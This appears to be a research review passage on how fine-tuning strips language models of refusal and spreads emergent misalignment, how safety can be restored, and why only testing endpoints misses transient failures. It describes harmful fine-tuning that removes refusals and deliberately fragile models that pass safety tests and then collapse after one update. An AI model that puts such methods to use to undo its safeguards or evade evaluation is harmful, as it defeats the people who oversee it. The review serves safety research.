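| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair left other new skills in place. A Llama model trained on a mixture of database queries and harmful examples scored 97.3% on the queries before the repair and 97.1% after. The method also converged within ten epochs for Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and for models damaged with 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues used ten examples with GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's service requires at least ten.

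The choice of example affects how well safety is restored. An algorithm chose the example from 256 candidates, looking for the one best able to restore safety without harming the new task. In a damaged Llama-2 model with an attack success rate of 95.2%, general refusals reduced the rate to between 0.0% and 0.3%, while a refusal specifically about malware reduced it only to 16.4%.

A model that refused every request would also have an attack success rate of zero. The scores on ordinary tasks rule out refusal that extreme, but the main tests don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, where excessive refusal would be most likely to appear.

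### Is the safety gradient really low-rank?

Zhang and colleagues explain the quick repair by the shape of the gradient. For each weight matrix, the gradient is itself a matrix, which a method called singular value decomposition splits into separate directions with strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. The share of the gradient in its $k$ strongest directions is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2}$$

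For a refusal example, the 20 strongest of the thousands of directions that such a matrix could have accounted for between 86% and 95% of the total. Changing the weights along just 20 directions restored safety. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety signal occupies a small subspace, which one example can cover, and that its main directions are nearly opposite to the harmful gradients.

The concentration is less surprising than it looks, because a short text can't produce anything else. The gradient for a weight matrix $W$ is a sum over the tokens of the text,

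$$\nabla_W L = \sum_t \delta_t\, x_t^{\top}$$

where $x_t$ is the input to the matrix at token $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the gradient at its output. Each term contributes a single direction, so the sum can't have more directions than the text has tokens. The repair example is fewer than twenty words long. A cooking tip of the same length would also have a gradient with few directions.

The comparison between examples is better evidence. Directions from one general refusal overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 (1 is complete overlap) with those from the average gradient of the whole safety set. This fits the claim that different refusals push the weights in similar ways. But if the average gradient covers many directions, an unrelated example could overlap with it too, so these figures need a baseline.

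Zhang and colleagues also prove that the number of steps needed for repair doesn't depend on the number of weights. Their bound is proportional to

$$r\,\frac{\ell}{\mu}\,\log\frac{L_0-L^*}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $L_0$ is the starting loss, $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the gap above $L^*$ at which training counts as converged. The constant $\ell$ limits the curvature of the loss, $\mu$ sets how steep the loss must be above its minimum, and the effective rank $r$ measures how many directions share the curvature. Under the same conditions, the standard analysis of gradient descent allows step sizes up to $1/\ell$ and gives the same bound without $r$, so the bound would be independent of the number of weights even without low rank. The theorem is therefore compatible with a fast repair but doesn't show that low rank causes it.

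A simpler explanation is that an answer's first words matter so much. The repair example trains the model to open with "Sorry", and a few updates may restore the probability of that opening as quickly as harmful training reduced it. Leong and colleagues' results suggest that harmful training also weakens the tendency to finish a refusal, so the repair probably strengthened that tendency too.

A model can regain its original score and still differ from the original model. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, models that had been trained toward a behaviour and then back again could move toward it faster the next time.

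### Realigning a misaligned model

A little further training can also reverse emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a version of GPT-4o that became misaligned after training on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. OpenAI's researchers then trained it on secure code in batches of four. After 35 steps, only one of its replies to the test questions (0.1%) was misaligned, and that reply was ambiguous. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, with 0.5% of replies still misaligned.

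OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports that recovery took 30 steps, or 120 examples. The paper also gives the figure of 120 examples, which would be 30 steps in batches of four, so 30 is probably the better figure.

The recovery used a fiftieth as many examples as the original training. But the misalignment may have appeared long before the model had seen all 6,000 examples, so this doesn't show that misalignment is fifty times easier to remove than to cause. Differences in answer length, which Rao and colleagues credited with much of a similarly quick recovery, could also have contributed to this one.

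The recovery was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model that recovered by training on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Health advice had largely stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects without fully removing the insecure coding it began with.

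Light training can also make a model misaligned. The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary answers written by people and found that it became mildly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps. They link this misalignment to the incoherence, so it may be closer to general disruption than to the broadly malicious behaviour that follows training on insecure code.

### Knowledge takes much longer to put back

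Teaching a model something it never learned takes much longer than getting it to refuse, comply or give bad advice, which all draw on abilities it already has. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to dangerous biology. They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text on that subject, for up to 10,000 steps.

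The filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as well as models that had learned the material and were then trained to suppress it. The learning rate was 0.00002, the same as in the six-step Llama-2 run.

A control experiment helps explain the difference. When the researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the dangerous material, the suppressed knowledge quickly returned, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Suppression had left the knowledge in the network, where even unrelated training could uncover it, but the filtered models contained little of it.

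The two tasks also differ in how much a model has to learn. To lose its refusals, a model only has to change its choice of whether to refuse, and the same change can affect its answer to almost every harmful request. The knowledge tests each had around a thousand questions on separate facts, and an update that teaches one fact does little to teach the rest.

*Deep Ignorance* proposes that filtering training data works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. In its tests, models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Tendencies don't depend on rare facts, so a model can learn them from a wide range of text.

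The contrast with refusal is still rough. The filtered models had no chat training, so they had no refusals to lose, and the tests measured whether they could identify correct answers. They also answered well when the prompt included a passage with the information they lacked.

### Is "rewrite" the right word?

When a model loses refusal within a few dozen steps, its inside changes less than the word "rewrite" suggests. *Deep Ignorance* quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who describe fine-tuning as adding a minimal "wrapper" around capabilities that remain underneath. The ten-step repair fits that description well.

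In another experiment, Lee and colleagues worked directly on the weights. They split the total weight change from harmful fine-tuning into separate directions and removed the two strongest from each matrix. This brought refusal rates back to between 76% and 100% in four models. Removing two random directions never brought them above 26%, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because random directions also carry less of the change. After a short run, much of what had disabled refusal lay in a very small part of the weight change.

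Longer training weakened the repair. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the two directions restored 99% of the original refusal rate after three epochs of harmful training but only 35% after eight. The repair also failed when the training was designed to get around it. "Wrapper" may therefore fit the changes made in the first few dozen steps but not those made over a long run.

Even a short run of harmful fine-tuning is better described as changing which of its existing behaviours a model uses than as adding a separate part that someone could remove. In the freezing experiments, when some layers could not be changed, training disabled refusal through others. The change can be small and easy to reverse, but it has no fixed location in the network that a developer could protect.

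## Whether training can stop after the task is learned and before misalignment spreads

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, because their models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average before misalignment became measurable. In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, however, longer training mostly moved a model along a fixed curve that links its misbehaviour on the training subject to its misbehaviour on other subjects, so stopping early would reduce both.

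The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a smooth curve can look like a late threshold. Whether they conflict at all depends largely on how close the models in the insecure-code experiment came to writing insecure code every time.

### Two personas, five models

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B, which has a different architecture from the other four. They trained each model towards one of two personas, or consistent patterns of behaviour. For the unsafe persona, they trained on dangerous advice about either medicine or extreme sports, then tested on both subjects and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repair and social life. For the sycophantic persona, they trained on answers that agreed with users' mistaken beliefs about either law or medicine, then tested on both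 subjects and on finance, security and sports.

A judge model decided whether each reply showed the persona. The in-domain rate is the share of replies showing it on questions about the training subject, and the out-of-domain rate is the share on questions about another subject. The experimenters varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², along with the dataset size, number of epochs, LoRA rank and other settings. They excluded any test in which at least a quarter of the replies were incoherent.

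### What the probit transform does

Rates are hard to compare near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 51% is a small change, but going from 98% to 99% halves the number of exceptions. The probit transform stretches both ends of the scale. It converts a rate $p$ into $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 97.7% becomes about 2, and 2.3% becomes about −2.

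Probits might fall on a straight line if each reply's safety depends on a hidden score. Suppose the score is an average $m$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$, and the reply is unsafe if the score is above zero. The rate of unsafe replies is then $\Phi(m/s)$, and its probit is $m/s$. If training raises $m/s$ for cooking questions by 0.6 for every unit it adds for medical questions, plotting the cooking probit against the medical probit gives a line with slope 0.6, while plotting the raw rates gives a curve.

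Mukherjee and colleagues fitted this line for each pair of subjects:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The intercept $\alpha$ is the out-of-domain probit when the in-domain rate is 50%. The slope $\beta$ is how much the out-of-domain probit changes for each unit change in the in-domain probit.

The method comes from image classification. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted accuracy on familiar kinds of images against accuracy on unfamiliar kinds for more than 3,000 trained models, and the points often fell on a nearly straight line. Checkpoints from the middle of training fell on the same line as finished models, so stopping early only moved a classifier along it. There were exceptions, including a set of tissue images on which models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals had between about 50% and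 95% accuracy on images from a new hospital.

### How well the line holds for personas

When training could change every layer, the fitted line accounted for at least 90% of the variation ($R^2 \geq 0.9$) for all 14 pairs of subjects in the main analysis, with the five models pooled. Common ways of restraining training barely changed the line's slope. For Qwen2.5-14B trained on medical advice, the slope varied by at most 0.13 across the LoRA and weight-decay settings on any test subject.

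The line was less reliable for predicting a new model. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, $R^2$ was negative, so the line did worse than a constant guess at the new model's average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both personas. The clearest exception was OLMo, whose slope for medical questions after training on extreme sports was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

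The high $R^2$ in the pooled fits is also weaker evidence of a linear relationship than it seems. The learning rates covered six orders of magnitude, so some models hardly changed while others changed a great deal. A line fitted to such widely spread points can have a high $R^2$ even if the relationship bends in the middle.

There is even less evidence about training length. Only Qwen2.5-14B had runs of one, two and three epochs (128, 256 and 384 steps at the standard dataset and batch size). Each was a separate, complete run with its own learning-rate schedule. Runs with a very low learning rate learned little and might resemble early checkpoints, but Mukherjee and colleagues report no checkpoints from within a run.

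Checkpoints saved during fine-tuning can follow a different trend from finished models. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of pretrained image classifiers after every epoch. Midway through fine-tuning, the classifiers did better on unfamiliar images than the trend for finished models predicted from their accuracy on familiar ones. By the end, this advantage had shrunk, and on some tests it had disappeared. Language models might depart from the trend in the opposite direction or not at all, and finding out requires testing their checkpoints.

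A good probit fit can't rule out a threshold either. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) found that two straight segments joined at a kink fit the raw accuracies of image models almost exactly as well as a probit line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found relationships that stayed curved after the probit transform when the training images contained misleading cues.

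### How a smooth curve can look like a late threshold

The following example uses an invented intercept of −1.5 and slope of 0.6. The last column is based on a tester comparing 100 replies from the fine-tuned model with 100 from a control model that never misbehaves. The tester would need at least six bad replies from the fine-tuned model to find a significant difference at the usual 0.05 cutoff.

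| In-domain rate | In-domain probit | Out-of-domain probit | Out-of-domain rate | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | −2.27 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0 | −1.50 | 7% | 66% |
| 90% | 1.28 | −0.73 | 23% | over 99% |
| 99% | 2.33 | −0.10 | 46% | over 99% |

The out-of-domain rate rises by less than 6 points as the in-domain rate rises from 10% to 50%, but by 23 points as the in-domain rate rises from 90% to 99%. If training raised the in-domain probit by the same amount at every step, the rise from 90% to 99% would take the last 29% of the steps and add a tenth of the in-domain gain but half of the out-of-domain gain. On a graph of raw rates, the model would seem to learn its task first and become misaligned afterwards, although the same equation relates the two rates throughout.

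The test makes the change look more abrupt. It would almost certainly classify the model as safe at an in-domain rate of 10%, and would still do so a third of the time at 50%.

These numbers don't reproduce an onset as late as 93% of the task, but a lower line with the same slope and an intercept of −3 does. On that line, the out-of-domain rate is 1.3% when the in-domain rate is 90%, 5.4% at 99%, and 12.6% at 99.9%. The corresponding chances of detection are 0.2%, 46% and 99%, so a developer would probably find no misalignment until the task was almost perfectly learned. Schreiber and Goldstein's larger test could detect smaller changes, but it would still miss those below a certain size.

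In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of learning-rate schedules, a small test gave misleading results. With 24 questions about harmful subjects, a run that had learned the bad advice better than another could still seem better aligned, by up to 14.4 points out of 100. With 320 questions, the largest such advantage was 1.5 points.

### Where the two results still disagree

Like Mukherjee and colleagues, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models trained on bad medical advice became misaligned while they were still learning the data. The dispute is about insecure code, which Mukherjee's team didn't use.

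A fixed line could explain some of the insecure-code results, such as the effect of the lower learning rate on GPT-4o. On the line with an intercept of −3, reducing the in-domain rate from 99.9% to 97.6% would keep 97.7% of task performance, as GPT-4o did. The out-of-domain rate would fall from 12.6% to 3.5%, a 72% drop that is close to GPT-4o's 76.5%. The match is only suggestive, because the GPT-4o figure is based on a difference in average scores, not a rate.

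Some of the open-model runs are harder to explain. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run had learned 100% of the task by step 8, but its misalignment grew substantially afterwards. If the out-of-domain rate were a fixed linear function of the in-domain rate, it couldn't rise while the in-domain rate stayed the same.

The coding test's ceiling may explain this. If the model wrote insecure code 99% of the time at step 8 and 99.9% at the end, its score would barely change while it was still learning the task, yet the out-of-domain rate could more than double. If the model had instead levelled off at 70%, there would have been no such hidden learning, and misalignment really would have spread after the task was learned. Schreiber and Goldstein report progress as a share of each run's total change, so a figure of 100% fits either case.

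They also found almost no correlation between task progress and their alignment score across checkpoints (0.07 on average), while the correlation for truthfulness was 0.62. A single rising curve should produce a clearly positive correlation even if it bends, so the low figure is evidence for two separate processes. The evidence is weak, though, because noise can hide the correlation in any run where misalignment hardly changes.

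Model size might matter too. The probit lines come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the models that consistently became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code.

Differences between judges are less likely to explain the disagreement. Mukherjee and colleagues rescored over half a million replies with a stricter rubric, taken from the original work on emergent misalignment. The share marked unsafe fell from 25.4% to 4.3%, but the probits still followed a line with a similar slope. A strict judge can still make misalignment appear to start later if it scores only the out-of-domain replies, because it lowers their unsafe rate without changing the measured progress on the task.

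A single smooth relationship with a low intercept seems more likely to explain most of the insecure-code results. However, some runs reached 100% early, so in the largest models there could still be a real gap between learning the task and misalignment spreading.

### Why near subjects separate less

Insecure code could have a lower line than bad advice because it is further from the test questions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured that distance in the original model, before any harmful training. They averaged the model's activations at the last token of each prompt in the fine-tuning data. A test prompt's distance was one minus the cosine similarity between its last-token activations and this average.

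Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models and had a judge score their answers to 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, chosen because a model could plausibly answer them harmfully. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation, and both choices make the relationship look stronger than it is for a single prompt.

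Other features of a prompt could explain part of the effect. Prompts close to the advice datasets also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more freedom to answer badly. Prompts close to the insecure code dataset did not show this tendency, yet distance still predicted harm. Distance did not predict how harmful the answers became after small changes in wording, such as adding a random token to the end of a prompt.

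In a more direct test, Li and colleagues changed the format of the training data but kept its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. Misalignment was 52.5% lower on average with the code format. Format may therefore explain part of the difference in misalignment between training on insecure code and training on bad advice, since most test questions look more like requests for advice than programming tasks.

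A test subject's distance from the training data would explain why early stopping works for some subjects and fails for others. If the subject is very close, the two rates rise almost together, so no checkpoint has one without the other. For a distant subject, the out-of-domain rate stays too low to detect until late in training. Li and colleagues tested only finished models, so the link to timing is an inference, but Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs support it. Their alignment test overlaps with dangerous medical advice, while their truthfulness test is probably further from it.

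| Model trained on bad medical advice | Last safe step, alignment | Last safe step, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 4 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 32 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 4 | 40 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | 4 |

In four of the six models, truthfulness held for at least 16 steps longer than alignment did. The tests may differ in sensitivity as well as in distance, so the exact gaps mean little.

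A test that mixes subjects near to and far from the training subject would blend several such curves into one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. The benchmark excludes every item on the training subject, so a request for malware doesn't count as out-of-domain for a model trained on insecure code. Even so, models with similar overall misalignment rates often misbehaved in quite different ways.

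### Changing the line instead of stopping on it

Mukherjee and colleagues did find one choice that altered the slope. They trained only three consecutive layers and froze the rest of the model. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repair, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three gave the lower slope for all ten pairs of subjects with unsafe advice. In Qwen2.5-14B, it also typically gave a slope 0.28 lower than training the whole model.

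A lower slope doesn't guarantee less spread, because the intercept could be higher. The experimenters checked this by pairing runs whose in-domain rates differed by at most two percentage points, one with the first layers trained and one with the last. The last-layer run had a lower out-of-domain rate in 63% of 1,450 comparisons, but the median difference was 2 points. When both runs had an in-domain rate of at least 50%, the last-layer run had the lower out-of-domain rate in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 points. Training the last layers therefore reduces spread mainly once a model has learned the behaviour well. About three quarters of the pairs came from Qwen2.5-14B, so the size of the reduction in other models is less certain.

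The method did not keep sycophancy from spreading outside the training domain. Whether training updated the first layers or the last, the out-of-domain rate was roughly equal to the in-domain rate. For this persona, neither stopping early nor choosing which layers to train would separate the two rates.

The reason for the effect on unsafe advice is unknown. One possible explanation is that early layers contain more general features. But when Mukherjee and colleagues added an unsafe direction to the activations without training, they got the most unsafe replies from the middle layers, and the effect did not fall steadily with depth. Training later layers also reduced how much a model's improvement on a reading-comprehension task carried over to new kinds of text and other languages, so a developer who limits the spread of bad behaviour this way may also limit the spread of a useful skill.

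### What would settle it

The missing experiment is a fine-tuning run on a very large model, such as DeepSeek-V3.1 or Qwen3-235B, with a checkpoint at every step and both the in-domain and misalignment rates reported in probit units. If the two rates follow a fixed line, the checkpoints will move diagonally along it from the first step to the last. If the model learns its task first, they will move right as the in-domain probit rises and then up as misalignment spreads. Repeating the run with bad advice on the same model would separate the effect of the data from that of model size. Secure code and good advice would be the controls.

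The test would need many replies per checkpoint. At a true rate of 1%, 100 replies give a probit with a standard error of about 0.37, which is too imprecise to tell a bend from noise. With 1,000 replies, the standard error falls to about 0.12. The test would also need a measure of the task that keeps changing as the success rate nears 100%. A rate of 100% has an infinite probit, so Mukherjee and colleagues add half a count before converting it. With 256 replies, a perfect score then becomes 2.9 and can't rise further, even if the model keeps learning. The average log-probability of insecure answers would avoid that limit.

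Early stopping can still be worthwhile if the line turns out to be fixed. In the first illustrative example, stopping at an in-domain rate of 90% instead of 99% halves the out-of-domain rate. The model would be less misaligned, but the developer would still have no reason to call it safe.

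## What is missed when only the first and last models are tested

Most fine-tuning studies use endpoint evaluation, testing a model only before and after training. Two scores can show that a run did damage, but not when the damage began, whether it was worse partway through, or how other training data would have affected the original model. Sometimes researchers have no alternative, as when OpenAI's service returned only the final fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. More often they could have saved and tested the models in between, and some who did found changes that the final score did not show.

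### Same answers, different gradients

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that, under mild conditions, no safety test of the starting model can guarantee that it will still be safe after its weights change. This holds for any set of questions, however long, and any way of scoring the answers.

Their definitions start from a set $\mathcal{O}$ of forbidden pairs, each made up of a question $x$ and an answer $y$ that the model should not give to it. A model $f_\theta$ has static alignment if $f_\theta(x) \neq y$ for every pair in the set. Post-update alignment also depends on a dataset $V$. One step of gradient descent on the loss $L$ for that dataset gives new weights

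$$\theta^+ = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta; V)$$

The model has post-update alignment for $V$ if it still avoids every forbidden pair with the weights $\theta^+$, whatever the step size $\alpha$. A step size of zero leaves the weights unchanged, so a model with post-update alignment must also have static alignment. The definition is lenient because it covers only one update, and fine-tuning usually takes many, but strict because it includes step sizes far larger than anyone would use.

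The proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$ and then by a matrix $W_2$. For any invertible matrix $A$, a second network could use $AW_1$ and $W_2A^{-1}$ instead. The product is the same, because $W_2A^{-1}AW_1 = W_2W_1$, so both networks give the same answer to every question. But their gradients differ, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other.

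The effect also appears when the matrices are replaced with single numbers. Suppose one network has weights 1 and 1, and another has weights 100 and 0.01. Both return their input unchanged. Each takes one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, on a loss that rises with the product of the weights at a slope of 1. In the first network, both weights fall to 0.999 and the product falls to 0.998. In the second, the gradient for the small weight is 100, so that weight falls from 0.01 to −0.09 and the product falls to about −9.

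With Adam, the first update would move every weight by 0.001, giving products of 0.998 and 0.900. The second network would still change fifty times as much as the first, but its output would not reverse.

Bakman and colleagues built fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to test whether language models can behave this way. They then gave the original and fragile models a single update on ordinary data, with a step size of 0.0001. Llama Guard 3 judged the models' replies to 500 harmful requests, and the table shows the share it marked as safe.

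| Model | Before the update | After one Alpaca update | After one Dolly update | After one maths update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral, original | 85.2% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the original, so a developer who compared the two on this test would have chosen it. The fragile Llama model's accuracy on trivia questions also fell from 54.9% to 8.1% after one Alpaca update. A separate fragile version, built to test privacy, revealed information about fictional authors that it had appeared to forget.

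A single trial update can also miss the problem. As the maths column shows, a developer who tried one update on maths problems would have found little wrong with either fragile model. Step size matters too, since Bakman and colleagues could not produce the effect at 0.00001.

They built these models on purpose, and they do not claim that ordinary training produces anything similar. The original models in the table changed little. The experiment therefore shows that a test of answers cannot rule out such fragility, but it does not estimate how common the fragility is. The fragile language models also do not fully match the case the theorem describes, because their answers are not identical to the originals', so a broad enough test might tell them apart.

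Simpler training histories do produce milder differences, as in the models that Huang, Chen and Dong trained toward a behaviour and then back. Even an accurate starting score can be a poor predictor of what the next few updates will do.

### The stability gap

Researchers in continual learning, the study of models that learn a series of tasks, usually tested a model only after it had finished each task. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) instead tested image classifiers after every update. They found that accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply when a new task began and then partly recovered, a pattern they named the stability gap.

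To limit forgetting, their classifiers used experience replay, a standard method that mixes stored examples of old tasks into each batch. The table gives the lowest accuracy the researchers observed on old tasks, averaged over tasks and five seeds. Split-MNIST consists of handwritten digits, Split-CIFAR10 of small photographs, and Mini-DomainNet of pictures in four styles, including sketches and paintings.

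| Benchmark | Tested every update | Every 10 updates | Every 100 updates | Every 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | 73.0% | 77.4% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Mini-DomainNet | 9.6% | 11.0% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| Split-CIFAR10 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

The columns differ only in the interval between tests. On Split-MNIST, testing every 100 updates hid about 18 points of temporary forgetting. On Split-CIFAR10, the averages are close to zero at every interval, but testing every 100 updates completely missed one task's drop to zero in two of the five seeds.

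De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by comparing the gradient from the new task with the gradient from replayed examples of the old tasks. When a model has mastered the old tasks, the replayed examples produce almost no gradient, so its first updates come almost entirely from the new task. These updates damage the old skills, which raises the loss on the replayed examples. The gradient from those examples then grows, and the model relearns part of what it lost.

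The gap was much larger when successive tasks had less in common. In one experiment, each task used the same digits as the last but rotated them further. The lowest accuracy on old tasks was 94.3% with rotations of 10 degrees and 69.2% with rotations of 80 degrees. Average accuracy at the end of training differed by only 6.6 points between the two settings.

Later work found the same pattern in other settings. According to *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024), it occurs even when a model can replay all its old data. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) reports a drop and recovery in language models during further pretraining, but its tests of medical performance were 5 billion tokens apart, far more than a few dozen fine-tuning steps would cover. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) still describes the stability gap as "theoretically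 underexplained".

The comparison with safety is limited because recovery in this account depends on replay. When De Lange and colleagues fine-tuned without replay, accuracy on a Split-MNIST task fell by an average of 86 points within ten updates and did not recover. Harmful fine-tuning doesn't normally include refusals that a model could relearn from, so a temporary loss of refusal would need another explanation.

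### A collapse within ten updates

A much faster drop and recovery can occur in speech recognition. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language-model part of three speech systems on recordings of five Chinese dialects. Each run took 391 AdamW updates at a constant learning rate, without warmup.

With a learning rate of 0.0001, all three systems made many more errors within the first few updates, both on the dialects and on standard Mandarin. By step 10 two of them were recovering, and they eventually learned the dialects about as well as they did at a tenth of that learning rate. A dialect test at the end would therefore have shown almost no sign of the collapse in those two. The loss, which developers usually watch during training, reflected the collapse only weakly. The third system never recovered properly, and none of the three did at a learning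 rate of 0.001.

The two systems that recovered still ended with worse Mandarin than before, and the early collapse was an obvious possible cause. To test this, Wang and colleagues repeated the runs with a modified start. They first applied scaled-down versions of the original run's updates to the new model, then gradually switched to the model's own updates, and trained it normally after step 70. This avoided the severe early collapse, but the model's Mandarin later declined toward the same poor level. A temporary collapse and lasting damage can therefore have different causes, even within one run.

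Safety researchers could therefore read too much into a brief early change. If refusal fell at step 5, recovered by step 20 and was slightly weaker at step 300, the early drop would not necessarily explain the later weakness.

### Refusal that fell and partly returned

There is some direct evidence that refusal can weaken early in fine-tuning and then recover. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on different versions of a harmless dataset and tracked its compliance with harmful requests for 300 steps. With the first version, harmful compliance rose early and then largely returned to its original level. With the second it recovered only in part, and with the third it never rose much. At step 300, the models trained on the first and third versions would have looked more alike than they had been earlier in training.

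"Early" here means early in a 300-step run, so the peak did not necessarily come within the first few dozen steps.

In longer runs, the same researchers mixed a more damaging set of harmless examples with ordinary ones, keeping the total at 1,000 examples. The table gives attack success rates after 1,000 steps.

| Share of damaging examples | Final attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 15% |
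| 50% | 15% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 72% |
| 100% | 94% |

When damaging examples made up an intermediate share of the dataset, refusal fell sharply during training and then partly recovered, so the final figures understate the drop. When they made up most of the dataset, the loss of refusal persisted. A developer who saw only the final figures might conclude that a half-and-half mixture had done moderate damage throughout, when the model may have been considerably less safe at an earlier step.

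Wang and colleagues think refusal returns when the model learns a narrow rule that fits the training data without changing how it responds to harmful requests. This explains why the damage would level off better than it explains why refusal would return. Once the model fits its data, there is no obvious reason for further training on harmless examples to restore refusal. Learning the narrow rule may reverse some of the earlier, broader changes, but the experiments did not test this.

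The attack success rate is also an imperfect measure because it comes from keyword matching. In the run that ended at 94%, a judge gave the replies an average harm score of only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. Spikes in the rate could therefore exaggerate the danger. Repeated runs would show how much of their shape came from chance.

### A small dose of driving data

Testing only the first and last models can also hide a loss of robustness in models other than language models. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned TransFuser, a driving model trained in a simulator, on 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 camera frames from real streets. For each amount of data, they measured how far the planned path was from a human driver's after two seconds, and how much the plan changed when they darkened or compressed the images.

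The planning error fell steadily, from 8.0 metres before fine-tuning to 1.4 metres after 20,000 frames. But after fine-tuning on the smallest number of frames, the model was 2.4 times as sensitive to darkened images as it was originally, and 3.4 times as sensitive to compressed ones. Both sensitivities were still above their original values at 20,000 frames. Testing only the original model and the 20,000-frame model would have missed the peak in sensitivity, and the planning error alone would not have revealed any increase. Since fine-tuning was measured in frames rather than gradient steps, the results don't show how many updates it took to reach the peak.

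A second model, ReCogDrive, had no such spike. Its sensitivity to both changes roughly halved after 1,000 frames. Replacing the camera images with plain grey also changed its plan less than before, and by 20,000 frames this response had fallen to 47% of its original size. Changing only the random seed lowered the response much less. The lower sensitivity therefore came partly from the model relying less on the camera images, so it wasn't simply an improvement.

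ReCogDrive's average error also hid a temporary decline in performance on turns. Over all frames, its planning error improved at every amount of fine-tuning data tested. But after fine-tuning on 1,000 frames, its error on turns was 15% higher than at the start, before falling to 21% below the starting level after 20,000.

### How far apart the checkpoints can be

Suppose that harmful compliance rises at step 5 and returns to normal after step 20. Checkpoints every 50 steps would all come after the spike and show no change, however many prompts the researchers used at each one. They would also miss the burst of internal change that Malhotra and colleagues found within the first 20 steps. Testing once per epoch often leaves even longer gaps between checkpoints.

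Doubling the step number between checkpoints gives much better coverage early in a run. Checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 require only nine tests, and two of them fall within the imagined spike. This schedule catches any change that lasts until at least twice the step at which it began, but it can miss a shorter one, such as a spike that starts at step 17 and ends at step 31.

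Saving the model usually takes fewer resources than testing it, particularly with LoRA, because only the small added matrices need storing. Researchers could therefore save the model at every step up to about 64, test the doubling schedule first, and then test the steps in between if a curve bends or two seeds give different results.

The testing schedule works best without warmup. With a 100-step warmup, the learning rates for the first eight steps add up to only 0.36 of the full learning rate, so the first four checkpoints would probably behave much like the original model. Researchers who need warmup should report the sum of the learning rates up to each checkpoint and keep testing at short intervals for longer.

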